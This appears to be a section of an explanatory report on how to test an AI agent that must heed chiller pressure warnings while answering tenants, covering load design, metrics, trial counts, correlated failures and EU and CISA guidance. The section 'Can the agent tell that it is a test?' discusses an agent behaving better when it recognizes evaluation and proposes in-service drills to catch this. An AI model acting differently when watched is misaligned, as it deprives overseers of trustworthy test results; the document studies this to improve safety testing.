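Matched trials also simplify the analysis, because only pairs with different outcomes count as evidence about diversion. Suppose that, out of 300 pairs, the agent missed the warning only when tenants were writing in 12 pairs, and only when they were not in 2. If conversation made no difference, each of those 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. Conversation would therefore be a likely cause of the extra misses.

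It also helps to test the agent with the same conversation in its context window as a finished transcript, with nobody waiting for a reply. If the agent still misses warnings, the cause is probably the length of the text, and if it doesn't, the cause is probably the tenant waiting for a reply in the live version.

### Raising the load

An agent can be busy in several ways, so the tester should vary them one at a time. The agent might have 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 conversations at once. Each might be 2,500, 10,000 or 40,000 tokens long. The tenants' requests might be easy, moderate or hard, from a question about parking to a day-by-day analysis of temperatures. The warning might arrive at the start, middle or end of a reply, or between replies.

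These settings give 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 180 combinations, which would need 54,000 trials at 300 each. Starting from one ordinary combination and changing one factor at a time takes 12 combinations and 3,600 trials, but it could miss problems that appear only when two factors are high at once. In TriggerBench, for example, a competing request lowered GPT-5.2's score twice as much in long conversations as in short ones. The tester should add a few combinations in which every factor is difficult.

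The timing of the test warning matters because a randomly timed one will usually miss the most dangerous moment. Suppose the agent's longest replies take 100 seconds and it then needs 30 seconds to lower the load. If a warning arrives in the first 10 seconds of such a reply, the agent will miss the two-minute deadline. If these replies take up a quarter of the agent's time, only 2.5% of random warnings will arrive in that window. A test with 100 random warnings would then have an 8% chance of missing the fault. A tester who releases the warning just after a long reply begins will find the fault on the first attempt.

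*Async-RBench* also times its reports to the agent's progress. If the agent never reaches the chosen point, the software releases the report after a maximum wait and logs that it did so. The building's tester would need the same precaution, because otherwise a trial could end before the agent received a warning and be mistaken for a success.

The simulated plant's clock must keep running while the model writes. The agent should also be tested with the same harness and model service it will use in the building, since a faster test server could make a slow agent look safe.

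### Measuring the decline

The protocol needs at least five measures:

- *Missed duties*: the share of warnings for which the agent did not lower the load enough within two minutes. The evidence should come from the simulated compressor rather than the agent's own report.
- *Response time*: the time from the pressure passing the limit to the compressor changing its load. Logging when the warning reached the model separates a slow harness from a model that ignored the warning.
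- *False interventions*: load changes when nothing was wrong. If a real warning comes once a month, one false intervention a day means about 30 for every real one.
- *Conversation quality*: how accurate and prompt the answers were, compared with the conversation-alone condition.
- *Resumption*: whether the agent went back to the tenant without a reminder, continued from the right place and checked the pressure again.

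The tester should not combine these into one score, because excellent conversation could then make up for missed warnings.

An average response time can be just as misleading. Suppose one agent always responds in 60 seconds, while another responds in 20 seconds 97% of the time and in 300 seconds the other 3%. The second agent's average is 28.4 seconds, less than half the first's, but only the first always keeps the chiller running. The 95th percentile, the time within which an agent handles 95% of warnings, also hides the problem, because it is 20 seconds for the second agent. With one warning a month, the second agent would let the chiller stop about once every three years, or 36 times a year across 100 such buildings.

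Warnings that the agent never answers must stay in the results. If the tester averages only the completed responses, an agent can improve its average by ignoring the difficult cases.

The next table uses invented results to show why the tester should keep adding load until something fails. "On time" is the share of warnings the agent handled within two minutes, and "answered" is the share of tenants who got a good answer within five minutes.

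| Conversations at once | Gradual agent, on time | Gradual agent, answered | Abrupt agent, on time | Abrupt agent, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| 8 | 99% | 65% | 100% | 97% |
| 16 | 98% | 30% | 41% | 52% |

With up to eight conversations, the abrupt agent is at least as good on both measures, so a tester who stopped there would prefer it. With 16, it loses most of the warnings. The gradual agent gives up conversation first, which matches the written priorities, and tenants' complaints would alert the engineer long before the chiller was at risk. The abrupt agent could still be the better choice if the harness reliably limited it to eight conversations. But the tester would have to find where between eight and 16 the collapse begins, and the limit should leave a margin below it.

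The tester should raise the load past the expected maximum, as Mars Pathfinder's engineers discovered. The tester should also lower the load again during a trial, because an agent with a backlog of promised replies may keep missing warnings after the load falls.

### How many trials are enough?

A perfect score does not prove that the miss rate is zero. If the agent misses a share p of all warnings and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that gives

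p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss in n trials raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. The tester would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further misses, to get the bound below 1%.

Waiting for 300 real warnings at one a month would take 25 years, so most trials have to be simulations. If each simulation took ten minutes, 3,000 would take 500 hours, or 25 hours with 20 running in parallel.

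The tester must choose the number of trials in advance and count all of them. Suppose an engineer keeps adjusting the prompt and runs 300 new trials on each version, but every version still misses 1% of warnings. Each version has only a 5% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of ten versions gets one is about 40%. The engineer should adjust the agent on one set of trials and test the final version on another. The bound applies only to the version tested, so a new model or harness needs new trials.

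### Trials that fail together

The 3/n rule depends on the trials being independent, and for language models they often aren't. If the tester writes ten conversations and runs each 30 times, the agent may handle every repetition of a conversation in the same way. In the worst case, the 300 trials provide no more information than ten, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. The tester therefore learns more from adding new conversations than from repeating old ones.

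An agent's failures on several warnings in one session may also share a cause. In AOS-Bench's 30-task workload, all 24 of Kimi K3's failures came from one of its three runs, so treating the 90 tasks as independent trials would make the result look far more certain than it is. The tester should count each session as one trial and start each one fresh.

In the real building, warnings and messages are likely to come together. A heat wave, for example, raises the pressure in the chiller and makes tenants write more often. Suppose the agent misses 0.1% of warnings normally and 10% when it is busy, and it is busy 5% of the time. Trials spread evenly over the year would give a miss rate of about 0.6%. But if 60% of real warnings come during busy periods, the true rate is about 6%. The tester should therefore match the load in the trials to the load when real warnings occur.

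Heat can also affect many buildings at once. If a company runs the same agent in 100 of them, one weakness in the agent could stop dozens of chillers on the same afternoon, with too few engineers to restart them all. A low average miss rate would not reveal this risk.

### Can the agent tell that it is a test?

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in service. A simulated plant contains many clues, such as tenants who never make typing errors or a warning that always comes just after a long question. Frequent warnings could improve the results even if the agent does not recognize the test, because each one puts the duty back into the recent conversation. Some trials should have many hours of routine messages and normal readings before the first warning.

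One check is to ask another model to sort a mixture of test logs and real ones. If it does much better than chance, the agent could probably tell them apart too. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the agent couldn't, since the agent may notice something the other model missed.

The tester could also run drills while the agent is in service. The harness would insert a false pressure reading during a real conversation and send the agent's command to a simulator instead of the chiller, which would keep running normally. The engineer would have to watch the real pressure throughout and be able to end the drill at once. Drills can't provide thousands of trials, but a few dozen could reveal a large difference between the agent's behavior in tests and in service.

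### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring such a protocol for some systems. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Written priorities and a maximum miss rate would fit this requirement well, but the rule does not specify the metrics or explicitly require a test with competing conversations.

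The rule does not yet apply to critical infrastructure. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the start from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Only one standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.

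Few building controllers would be in the critical infrastructure category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, and there seems to be no final version. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions that a system must meet:

- Its developer intends it as a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
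- It helps run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- A government has designated the organization using it as a "critical entity".

The office building's agent would probably meet none of them. Cooling is not on the list, an ordinary landlord is unlikely to be a critical entity, and the chiller has its own safety switch. An agent that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center could qualify, since the European Commission gives that as an example of a high-risk system. The Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. So an independent backup, which protects well against diversion, might also free an operator from the duty to test the agent.

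Systems already in use before December 2, 2027, will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. McCann FitzGerald's briefing does not address whether replacing the language model would count as a significant change, although a new model could completely alter how an agent sets priorities.

The voluntary guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies covers the office building more clearly, because its definition of operational technology includes building management systems. The agencies recommend testing AI systems for delays and other effects on safety, first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. They also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones and to log inputs and outputs with timestamps.

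None of this specifically calls for a test in which people compete for the agent's attention. But the agencies recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control, and the protocol could help set one. For example, if the agent began to miss warnings at 12 conversations, the harness could switch the compressor to an ordinary control program at eight.
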